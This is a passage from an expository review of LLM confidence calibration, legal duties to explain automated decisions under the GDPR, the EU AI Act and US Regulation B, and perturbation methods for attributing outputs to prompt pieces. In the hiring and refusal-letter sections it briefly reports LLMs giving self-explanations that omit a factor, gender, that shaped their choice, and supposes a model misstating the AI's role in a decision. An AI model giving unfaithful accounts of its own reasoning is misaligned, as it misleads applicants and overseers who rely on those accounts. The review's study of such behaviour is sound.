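With $n$ answers in $M$ confidence bands $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the general formula is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a band and conf is the average confidence.

A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence to every answer has a perfect expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help a doctor decide which answers to check. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) similarly reports that adjusting a single parameter removed most of the calibration error of two overconfident models, but letting models skip low-confidence questions helped substantially only with the most accurate model.

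Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Four of the results were:

| Model | Right answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini was more accurate than Claude but less well calibrated. Specialty mattered even more. The average error was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for "medicine" could mislead a public health doctor. A model that is too cautious can also have an error of 0.10, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to interpret that figure as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten.

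*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for high-stakes work, where people are more likely to want help with hard cases. Patients have little protection against this overconfidence. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested older models, 88% of the most serious errors came with high confidence.

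### When the right answer is missing

Exam questions always include the right answer, unlike the verapamil record, which lacked the most important fact. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right option in 500 medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". On the original questions, GPT-5 was close to calibrated, with 83% accuracy and 81% average confidence. With the right option gone, it chose "insufficient information" only 19% of the time, and its average confidence was still 69%. GPT-4o, an older and less well-calibrated model, chose it 38% of the time. In a separate test on the original questions, warning GPT-5 that the information might be incomplete lowered its confidence by about one point.

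This test was somewhat unfair to the models, because a question can contain enough information for a diagnosis that isn't on the list, and "none of these" would then be the accurate choice. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, offered that choice in a legal test. Each item was an excerpt from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, and the model had to pick the holding, meaning what the earlier court had decided, from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six generative LLMs still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

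Demir also tested decision models, which became available in September 2026 and return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also declined to answer 26% of the items that did contain the right one. In medicine, *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models, including Jev, and found that most had trouble recognising that the right answer was missing.

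How cautious a system should be depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of Demir's items and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. If the two errors are equally bad, the totals per 100 items are 21.4 without the second check and 22.1 with it, so the check gains nothing. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, the weighted totals are 95.0 without the check and 59.7 with it. Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is, and thinks the lawyer or firm should choose that ratio, not the vendor.

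Lawyers also use general chatbots, which offer no such setting. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often chatbots reached a wrong legal conclusion while rating their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. Meta AI did so in 31.7% of cases and ChatGPT in 6.7%.

### What professionals ask for

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) draws on interviews with home-care nurses in Germany and observations of their work. The nurses made high-stakes decisions under time pressure, and they varied in technical knowledge and command of the language. They needed help with the immediate task and explanations they could learn from over time. A single text may not meet both needs, because a nurse changing a dressing wants an instruction and may want the reason for it only after the shift.

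In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), seven medical professionals compared pairs of LLM answers to health questions and then discussed them. Most thought the models could be useful aids, particularly for trainees and for experienced clinicians with complex cases. One wanted the models to avoid definitive language because clinical situations are so complicated.

For *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) first ran two workshops for customer service staff. In the first, 13 IT support agents and managers checked ChatGPT's answers to technical problems by trying the suggested steps, and noticed that the right steps differed between a browser and an app. In the second, 12 participants found sources and alternative answers useful, and wanted more guidance on writing prompts. The researchers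 also reviewed 107 experiments on explainable AI. They then built a support assistant for a mobile phone provider with seven explanation features, each based on a type of human reasoning, and asked eight people to think aloud while using it.

| Feature | What the user sees | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| References | Links to the retrieved sources | Wanted clickable links and text snippets, and doubted forum posts |
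| Highlighting | Colours for how important each phrase was | Liked the colours but found the labels unclear |
| Similar cases | The nearest cases in the database | Found them cluttered and too long |
| Suggested prompts | Three related questions | Found them too close to the original question |
| Critical information | Details that would change the answer | Found them repetitive and hard to interpret |
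| Confidence score | A number from 0 to 1 | Found it too high, and some feared blind trust |
| Chain of thought | The steps from search to answer | Liked the structure but found the steps vague |

A more basic problem than the confidence score's size was that the software calculated it from the similarity between texts in the retrieval system, which doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. Some participants wanted to see a score only when the system was uncertain. Some also took agreement between alternative answers as a sign of correctness. This is an informal version of semantic entropy, and both fail when the system repeats a mistake.

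Participants paid most attention to the answer itself. One trusted it more because it included the phrase "for some users", and another because it used technical vocabulary, but neither is evidence that the answer was correct. Participants also complained that there was too much text and asked for explanations that appear only when they press a button.

The evaluation provides little evidence about high-stakes settings. A wrong answer about a mobile phone rarely hurts anyone, the eight participants were generative AI users and experts, none of them support agents, and nobody measured whether the features helped people catch errors. Dropping the critical-information feature because these participants disliked it would be a mistake. In the verapamil case, the question "Why does she take this?" would have helped more than the other six features combined.

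### Validated or readable models instead of explanations

Some researchers think high-stakes users shouldn't rely on explanations of opaque models at all. Rudin argues for using readable models instead. If a separate explanation matched a model's behaviour perfectly, it would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods can't be trusted to explain decisions about individual patients and may falsely reassure doctors, and that thorough testing of the model is a better safeguard.

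*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) cites Rudin on the dangers of opacity, then turns to LLMs to make explanations more accessible. This doesn't answer Rudin's objection, because an explanation can become easier to read without becoming more faithful.

The medication study supports the case for testing. The model's output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%), and a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would learn more from that figure than from explanations of its outputs. But test results depend on what is measured. The same system was right 95.7% of the time about whether a patient had any problem that needed action. That figure is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before judging each case. Normand and colleagues estimated that the clinician agreed with the model more often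 than two runs of the model would have agreed with each other.

Testing also gives a doctor only an overall error rate. Knowing that about half of the outputs contain a mistake is a good reason to check the one for a particular patient, but it doesn't help the doctor find any mistake in it. Some laws also give people a right to reasons for decisions about them, however well the system performs in tests.

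The argument for readable models is strongest where the task is narrow. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) compares a clinic's simple linear score with a chatbot. When a clinician changes a blood test result from "pending" to "elevated", anyone can predict how the score will change. The chatbot's recommendation and rationale also change, but there is no stable set of factors to check the change against. On this view, users need to be able to inspect and edit a lasting structure and predict the effect of their edits. An LLM with editable intermediate steps might one day allow this.

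Readable models can still be wrong. A rule that raises an alert whenever a patient with heart failure takes verapamil would be clear but would miss the reason for the prescription, as the LLM did. Normand and colleagues attributed only 14% of the failures to factual errors and the rest to poor handling of context. For example, the LLM flagged ramipril prescriptions of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as duplicates, although the patient needed both to make up a dose of 3.75 mg. A rule against duplicates would make the same error, but a pharmacist could see why and correct it.

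For a closed question, such as whether two drugs interact, a hospital should prefer a readable rule. An LLM can still collect the relevant facts and draft a letter, but for the letter the hospital has to rely on testing and on explanations a doctor can check.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) states that in life-critical fields an explanation must accurately reflect the reasons behind a model's decision. Developers and auditors need this because they are trying to understand the system. A doctor, however, is trying to find out whether the advice is right. An explanation that points to a heart failure entry in the patient's record helps with that even if the model never used the entry, because the doctor can open the record and check.

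## What explanations does the law require?

Unlike a doctor who can check a patient's record, an applicant refused a loan by an automated system needs an explanation that accurately describes how the model decided. If the lender blames the applicant's debts when the model marked them down for their address, they may spend a year paying off the debts, be refused again, and never learn that they had grounds for a complaint. The law therefore has to take faithfulness into account for decisions like this, although lawyers rarely use the word.

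### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In the EU, the main duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the Court calls CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic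 data, and this information suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian federal court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court.

The Vienna court hearing CK's new case appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

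The CJEU required a shorter explanation, holding that people have a genuine right to a concise and intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the process doesn't achieve this, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. But a company can't refuse to explain on the ground that its system is complicated. The Court reasoned that people need to know the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR rights to contest it and give their point of view.

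For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Vienna court was free to adopt the suggestion or not. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A lender that relies on a counterfactual about income would therefore be wise to list the other data it used too.

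The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the result it sent CK differed from the one that led to the refusal. However, CK can't tell whether an explanation is true just by reading it. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to verify it, and the CJEU gave her a right to the explanation but did not guarantee her the means to check it.

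If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. This procedure works well when the company holds the information, but a lender that rents a closed language model may have little to hand over, because it has never seen the model's activations or training data.

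### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, explains that the CJEU made this harder in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on the score.

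*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, makes a decision based on the system's output. The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

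Annex III covers credit scoring, hiring, exam marking, the pricing of life and health insurance, decisions about public benefits, and the triage of emergency patients, among other uses. Article 86 excludes one group on the list, safety components of critical infrastructure. It also doesn't cover software that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, since the Act deals with those products in Annex I. The woman on verapamil would probably have no right under Article 86 even if she lived in the EU.

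Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 covers any use of a system that could materially influence the outcome, so the duty to explain applies even when a human makes the decision. An accompanying recital is narrower and refers to decisions based "predominantly" on the output. Wendehorst drafted earlier proposals that contributed to the article, and so is not a neutral reader. But the broad reading is sensible, because the requirement to describe the AI system's role would mean little if the system always decided alone.

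Lawyers also debate an exemption in Article 6(3), which removes an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions. If deployers could claim this exemption, a bank could refuse every request for an explanation by asserting that the score had hardly mattered. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that the exemption applies when the system's provider qualifies for it, but that a deployer can't avoid the duty to explain by saying it used a high-risk system in a minor way.

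Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. It also requires the explanation to come from the organisation that makes the decision. CK got her ruling against the credit agency, but under Article 86 she would have to ask the phone company. A company that only buys a score may not be "using" the AI system that produced it, in which case she might have nobody to ask.

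### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

On its plain wording, Article 86 already applies. The amendments to the Act skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so they leave Article 86 unchanged. The consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps the August 2026 date for everything outside a short list of exceptions, and Article 86 isn't on that list. Two law firm publications, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* and the client briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), state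 in general terms that the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't specifically address.

One could also argue that the right doesn't apply until December 2027, though the argument isn't conclusive. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives that date for the rules on Annex III systems in general. Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. However, Article 86 also refers directly to the list in Annex III. In addition, the legislators justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank can tell a customer why it refused a loan without either.

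Article 111(2) looks like a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III starts to apply, "this Regulation" applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, and "this Regulation" includes Article 86. On a literal reading, then, a bank that uses a credit model bought in 2025 does not have to give an explanation under Article 86 today and may never have to. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* points out that if a single unit was sold before the deadline, the same exemption covers later units of that model.

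*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that hiring software marketed before December 2027 might stay outside it "indefinitely". Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

Someone who is refused a loan today can cite Article 86, but the bank will probably dispute that it applies. They may also not know that the bank used an AI system. Article 26(11) will require deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they use one in a decision about them, but it is among the postponed provisions. Until a court settles whether Article 86 applies, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

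### United States law

American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so Regulation B also requires faithfulness. In other respects, it requires less than the CJEU does. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

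The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented scores show:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
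|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Debts | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| Payment history | 25 | 30 | 30 |

The applicant lost the most points on debts (15) when compared with people who barely passed, but on income (20) when compared with all applicants. A letter based on either comparison would be accurate, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to get the loan next time. SHAP's usual baseline, the average prediction, is closer to the comparison with all applicants.

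Bank supervisors have a separate interest in whether a lender's models work. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on this (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor statistical models, but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of both.

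The new guidance is not enforceable and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Because it excludes generative AI, a bank can follow it fully without testing whether the letters its language model writes are accurate. Other laws still apply to generative AI, so a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even when a language model writes them.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, it must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on this exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026, though guidance can't change the statutory condition. The 2022 version recommended that developers describe the software's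 logic, data and testing in plain language and make missing patient information visible to the clinician.

That last recommendation fits the verapamil case well, since the model gave its advice without knowing why the patient took the drug. The statute is about whether clinicians can judge the advice for themselves, and a link to a real guideline would help them do that. A fluent rationale that clinicians can't check shouldn't count, because they would be relying on the software for the reasons as well as the recommendation.

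### A refusal letter drafted by a language model

Suppose a lender operates in both the EU and the US. A statistical model scores each application, and an LLM drafts the letters. The applicant from the earlier loan example earns 30,000, lost more points on income than on debts, and would have been approved with an income of 45,000.

If the LLM receives only the application and the word "refused", it may write that the applicant's credit history is too short, because refusal letters often give that reason. The letter would appear to comply with the law in both jurisdictions, but the reason it gives would be false. The table compares this letter with others the lender could send. Its verdicts are based on an interpretation of the legal texts, and a court could disagree.

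| What the lender sends | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit model's full formula | No, too complex | No, not clear | No, doesn't pick out the main reasons |
| "You did not reach our minimum score" | No | No | No, expressly ruled out |
| "You would have been approved on 45,000" | Probably, with a list of the data used | Only if it also describes the AI's role | Not on its own, because it omits the debts |
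| The largest SHAP factors | Probably, with a plain account of how they counted | Only if it also describes the AI's role | Yes, if the ranking is accurate |
| Reasons the LLM inferred from the application | Only appears to | Only appears to | Only appears to |
| The words in the prompt that shaped the letter | No, explains the wrong system | No | No |

A letter that combines the sound parts can be short:

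> We refused your application mainly because your income is low for this loan and your existing debts are high. A computer model scored your application using your income and debts, and a member of staff followed its recommendation. The model would have approved you with the same debts and an income of 45,000. You can send us more information, challenge the decision, or ask a person to reconsider it.

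Every statement in this letter must come from a source other than the LLM. The reasons come from the SHAP values, the figure of 45,000 from running the credit model again, and the sentence about the member of staff from the lender's records. For that last sentence, an LLM might well write that "our team carefully reviewed your application", which would misstate the AI's role if an employee had approved 200 refusals in an hour. For Regulation B, a fixed template with the main factors filled in would be enough without an LLM, and it couldn't invent a reason.

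The duties are much harder to meet if the LLM also makes the decision, because it has no fixed list of factors to report. The lender could run the application many times with different incomes and tell the applicant, for example, that the model refused 9 times in 10 at 30,000 and 1 time in 10 at 45,000. That would describe the procedure accurately, but it would also reveal that the applicant might have got the loan on another run. Asking the LLM for its reasons would produce a simpler letter, but in Matton and colleagues' hiring experiment such reasons left out gender even though it affected the choice. A lender that copied such reasons into its letters could, perhaps unknowingly, conceal discrimination while appearing to comply with the law.

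### Do technical explanations serve the law's purpose?

Some legal scholars doubt that a technical explanation, even a faithful one, gives people what they need. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that lawyers should interpret "explanation" broadly. It proposes that the aim should instead be "justifiable AI", a term still rare in the literature.

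Explaining what caused a decision doesn't show that the decision was justified. If SHAP accurately shows that an applicant lost 15 points because of their address, the applicant still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to use the address or whether 15 points was a reasonable penalty. Those questions depend on legal standards that no attribution method contains. Wendehorst and Dorffner list several from the EU's new consumer credit rules. Lenders must assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records, or discriminate by nationality or place of residence.

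The CJEU reasoned in CK's case that people need to know what a system did with their data before they can argue that it was unlawful. An account of the causes of a decision is therefore necessary, though it isn't enough. An applicant who learns that their address lowered their score by 15 points at least knows what to complain about.

Requiring lenders to justify a decision, but not to give an explanation faithful to how it was made, would make matters worse when LLMs write the letters, because LLMs are very good at producing acceptable reasons for almost any decision. A lender should have to show which factors the system used and then defend each of them.

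Some unlawful decisions can't be detected from any single explanation, even a faithful one. If a credit model penalises a spending pattern that is common in one ethnic group, each applicant in that group may receive an accurate letter about their spending. Finding the problem requires comparing many people's results. The Vienna expert's list of a year's scores was meant to help CK verify her own, but with enough information about the other customers, it could also help reveal this kind of problem. CK may never see such a list, but the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand the records they need for an investigation.

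## Which parts of the prompt caused the output?

One way to find out whether a phrase in a prompt affected the output is to change the phrase, run the model again and compare the results. Researchers call this perturbation, and the developer's note in the verapamil example relied on it. Perturbation only requires running the model, so a hospital or a bank can use it on a commercial system without access to the model's activations.

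The developer in that example had already guessed which entries to delete. Without a guess, software has to search the whole prompt.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals and colleagues designed a search of this kind. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a small set of pieces of the prompt without which the output would no longer tend to have a certain property. The algorithm works in five steps:

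1. The user chooses a property, a classifier that detects it, and a threshold, such as 5 outputs in 10.
2. The software runs the original prompt several times and scores the outputs. If the score doesn't exceed the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
3. It replaces one piece of the prompt with underscores, runs the altered prompt the same number of times and records the new score. It repeats this for every piece.
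4. Any piece whose masking brings the score down to the threshold is an explanation by itself.
5. The software then tries combinations of the remaining pieces, smallest first. It skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found, so no explanation includes a piece it doesn't need.

The search ends after five explanations or 60 seconds, whichever comes first. A piece can be a word, a sentence or a whole document, and this choice largely determines how many runs are needed. With ten runs per version, a ten-word headline takes 110 runs to test word by word and another 450 to test every pair. A 300-word patient record would take 3,010 runs for single words and another 448,500 for pairs, so masking sentences makes more sense for long prompts.

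### How many runs are enough?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants to know whether the phrase "refuses meals" makes a model recommend hospital admission. The model recommends it in 14 of 20 letters written from the full notes, and in 4 of 20 after the developer masks the phrase. The shares are 0.70 and 0.20, so the difference is 0.50. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a difference from its true value, is

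$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{20}} \approx 0.14$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.23 to 0.77. Masking the phrase almost certainly made admission less likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Halving the standard error would take four times as many runs.

One run before masking and one after would prove little. If the true shares are 0.70 before and 0.20 after, the chance of seeing admission only in the first run is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%, so a single pair of runs would miss this large effect almost half the time. If masking did nothing and both shares were 0.70, the same pattern would still appear 0.70 × 0.30, or 21%, of the time, wrongly suggesting an effect.

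Rare output properties take more runs to detect. If a prompt leads to toxic text 4% of the time, 20 runs have a 44% chance of containing no toxic text, and 100 runs have a 2% chance.

Searching also produces false alarms because the software tests so many pieces. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 80% of the time and none of its words matters. If the software masks one word and generates ten articles, five or fewer will lean right about 3% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten words passes as an explanation is 28%, and it rises to about 84% if the search also tries every pair. A developer can guard against this by retesting each explanation on fresh runs.

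### Political leaning, toxicity and sentiment

Goethals and colleagues tried the algorithm on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, in three case studies. They then used OLMo to check whether the words and sentences the algorithm had flagged were useful for other purposes.

| Property | Prompts | Pieces masked | Runs per version | Follow-up result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news | Headlines | Words | 10 | 49.8% right-leaning from new headlines rich in flagged words, 38.3% from random headlines |
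| Toxicity | Unfinished sentences | Words | 100 | 3.0% toxic from new prompts built on flagged words, 2.3% from prompts built on any words in the most toxic prompts, 0.6% from the original dataset |
| Negative sentiment | Story prompts | Sentences | 10 | Average negativity of 0.28 after rewording flagged sentences, 0.31 after rewording random ones, 0.39 with no rewording |

In the first study, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", 8 of 10 articles from each model leaned right. With Llama, masking "RFK" reduced that number to 3. With OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0, but masking the word "to" also reduced it to 1.

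Chance is unlikely to explain that last result, because if the true rate were 80%, a result as low as one article in ten would occur about four times in a million. The word "to" probably doesn't carry a political slant either. For another headline, "Israel orders Al Jazeera to close its local operation", masking "its" reduced OLMo's right-leaning articles from 10 to none. The row of underscores is a more likely cause, because a headline with a visible gap is unusual and the model may continue it with something other than a normal news story. The researchers got comparable results with the models' own masking tokens, but these also leave a visible gap.

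The explanations in the toxicity study depend heavily on the classifier. One prompt began with a cute little girl and her piglet, and the classifier labelled 26 of OLMo's 100 continuations as toxic. Masking "piglet" reduced this to 1. The explanation would look the same whether OLMo had written insults or the classifier had mislabelled harmless remarks about pigs as insults, so someone has to read the outputs to find out which happened.

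Explanations in the sentiment study averaged just over two sentences, compared with about one word in the other two studies. One prompt was a mock argument about the right to own a dog. Llama's continuations scored 0.96 for negativity, and masking two sentences that called interference with dog owners immoral brought the score to zero. Masking either sentence alone wasn't enough, so a method that tests one piece at a time could easily overlook such a pair.

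### Comparing a change with a harmless paraphrase

In the table's sentiment results, rewording the flagged sentences lowered negativity by 0.11, while rewording randomly chosen sentences lowered it by 0.08. The reductions were similar partly because 31.6% of the randomly chosen sentences were also in the explanations. But much of the improvement may have come from rewording any sentences, especially as the model that reworded them may tend towards a cheerful tone.

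Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show that this problem affects perturbation experiments in general. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 14.9% rate alone is therefore not good evidence of gender bias.

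Any edit to a prompt changes both its meaning and its wording, and either may affect the output. The researchers therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. The share matters because, in one of their tests, the model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens and 14% of the time when it altered 60%.

They applied this control to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all of them tests of colourful language on the smaller of two models. Repeated sampling didn't solve the problem. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 had effects larger than the model's randomness, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

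Some effects are still detectable with the paraphrase control. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies and asked a model whether the person was a professor or a nurse, "professor" became slightly less likely for women. The shift changed few answers but was clear in the probabilities. But finding no difference between changing the gender and paraphrasing doesn't prove that gender has no influence. The medical datasets were small, and a paraphrase of a patient's story can accidentally change its meaning, which makes the control too strict.

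In the political case study, Goethals and colleagues replaced the flagged words in 100 headlines with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", and the share of right-leaning articles fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. They didn't replace an equal number of other words in the same headlines as a control, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the flagged words.

### Giving every word a score

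A counterfactual explanation lists pieces that are enough to change the result. Input attribution methods instead give every piece a score. SMILE does this by fitting a simple model to the results of many perturbations, as LIME does. Dehghani adapted it to generative models in a version called gSMILE. The software creates versions of the prompt with different words left out and generates an output from each. For each version $j$, it measures the distance $\Delta_j$ between the new output and the original one, based on how far apart their words are in meaning. It then finds the word scores $\theta$ that minimise

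$$\sum_{j} w_j \big(\theta_0 + \theta^\top z_j - \Delta_j\big)^2, \qquad w_j = e^{-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2}$$

Here $z_j$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present, and $\delta_j$ is the distance between the altered prompt and the original. The weight $w_j$ gives more influence to versions closer to the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The user doesn't have to choose a property or a classifier, but a high score doesn't show what changed in the output.

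The software also discards altered prompts whose effect on the output isn't statistically significant. This reduces noise but could remove evidence that a word doesn't matter.

Dehghani compared the scores with hand-made labels marking the important words in ten prompts. A randomly chosen important word outscored a randomly chosen unimportant one 84% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. This measures plausibility, since the labels record what a person expected to matter.

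Other results were weaker. Adding a meaningless symbol to the end of a prompt changed which words the method picked out. The overlap between the original and new sets of words (shared words divided by all words in either set) was only 0.44 to 0.62. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the linear formula accounted for 71% of the variation in GPT's outputs over 32 altered prompts, but only 34% over 64. The formula, which adds up separate word scores, may therefore be too simple even for a six-word question.

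Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are the other common way to score words. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, apply SHAP's formula to the $n$ tokens of a prompt. In place of the credit model's prediction, they use the similarity between the answer $r(S)$ to a prompt containing only a set of tokens $S$ and the answer $r(N)$ to the full prompt:

$$v(S) = \cos\big(r(S), r(N)\big)$$

The formula needs this figure for every possible set of tokens, and most sets aren't sentences. For "refuses meals because she is afraid of gaining weight", the sets include "meals she of" and "because afraid weight", which no doctor would type. A token's score therefore depends partly on how the model responds to nonsense.

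A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible sets of tokens, which is about a million for 20 tokens and about $10^{30}$ for 100. TokenSHAP tests the prompt with each token removed in turn, plus a random sample of other sets. For each token, it then subtracts the average similarity without the token from the average with it. This doesn't quite estimate the Shapley value, because it gives every set equal weight. Even if it used all the sets, it would produce a related quantity called the Banzhaf value.

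In a test that inserted random words into prompts, TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. Randomly assigned scores should show no gap, but they showed one of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may be noise.

Naudot and colleagues compare several ways to reduce the number of model runs. With ten symptoms in a prompt, the full calculation takes 10,240 runs, or 1,024 if stored answers are reused. Removing one symptom at a time takes 11. A compromise, varying only three neighbouring symptoms at a time and keeping the rest, takes at most 64. When they asked GPT-4.1 mini for diagnoses, this compromise matched the full calculation more consistently than removing single symptoms did.

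Scores also struggle with facts that work together. Suppose a model recommends admission because of two facts, low blood pressure and refusal of meals. Either fact may be enough by itself, or the model may need both. Counting the recommendation as 1 and its absence as 0, the methods give these results:

| Method | Either fact is enough | Both facts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one fact at a time | 0 for each | 1 for each |
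| Shapley value | 0.5 for each | 0.5 for each |
| Prompt-counterfactual explanation | The two facts as a pair | Each fact separately |

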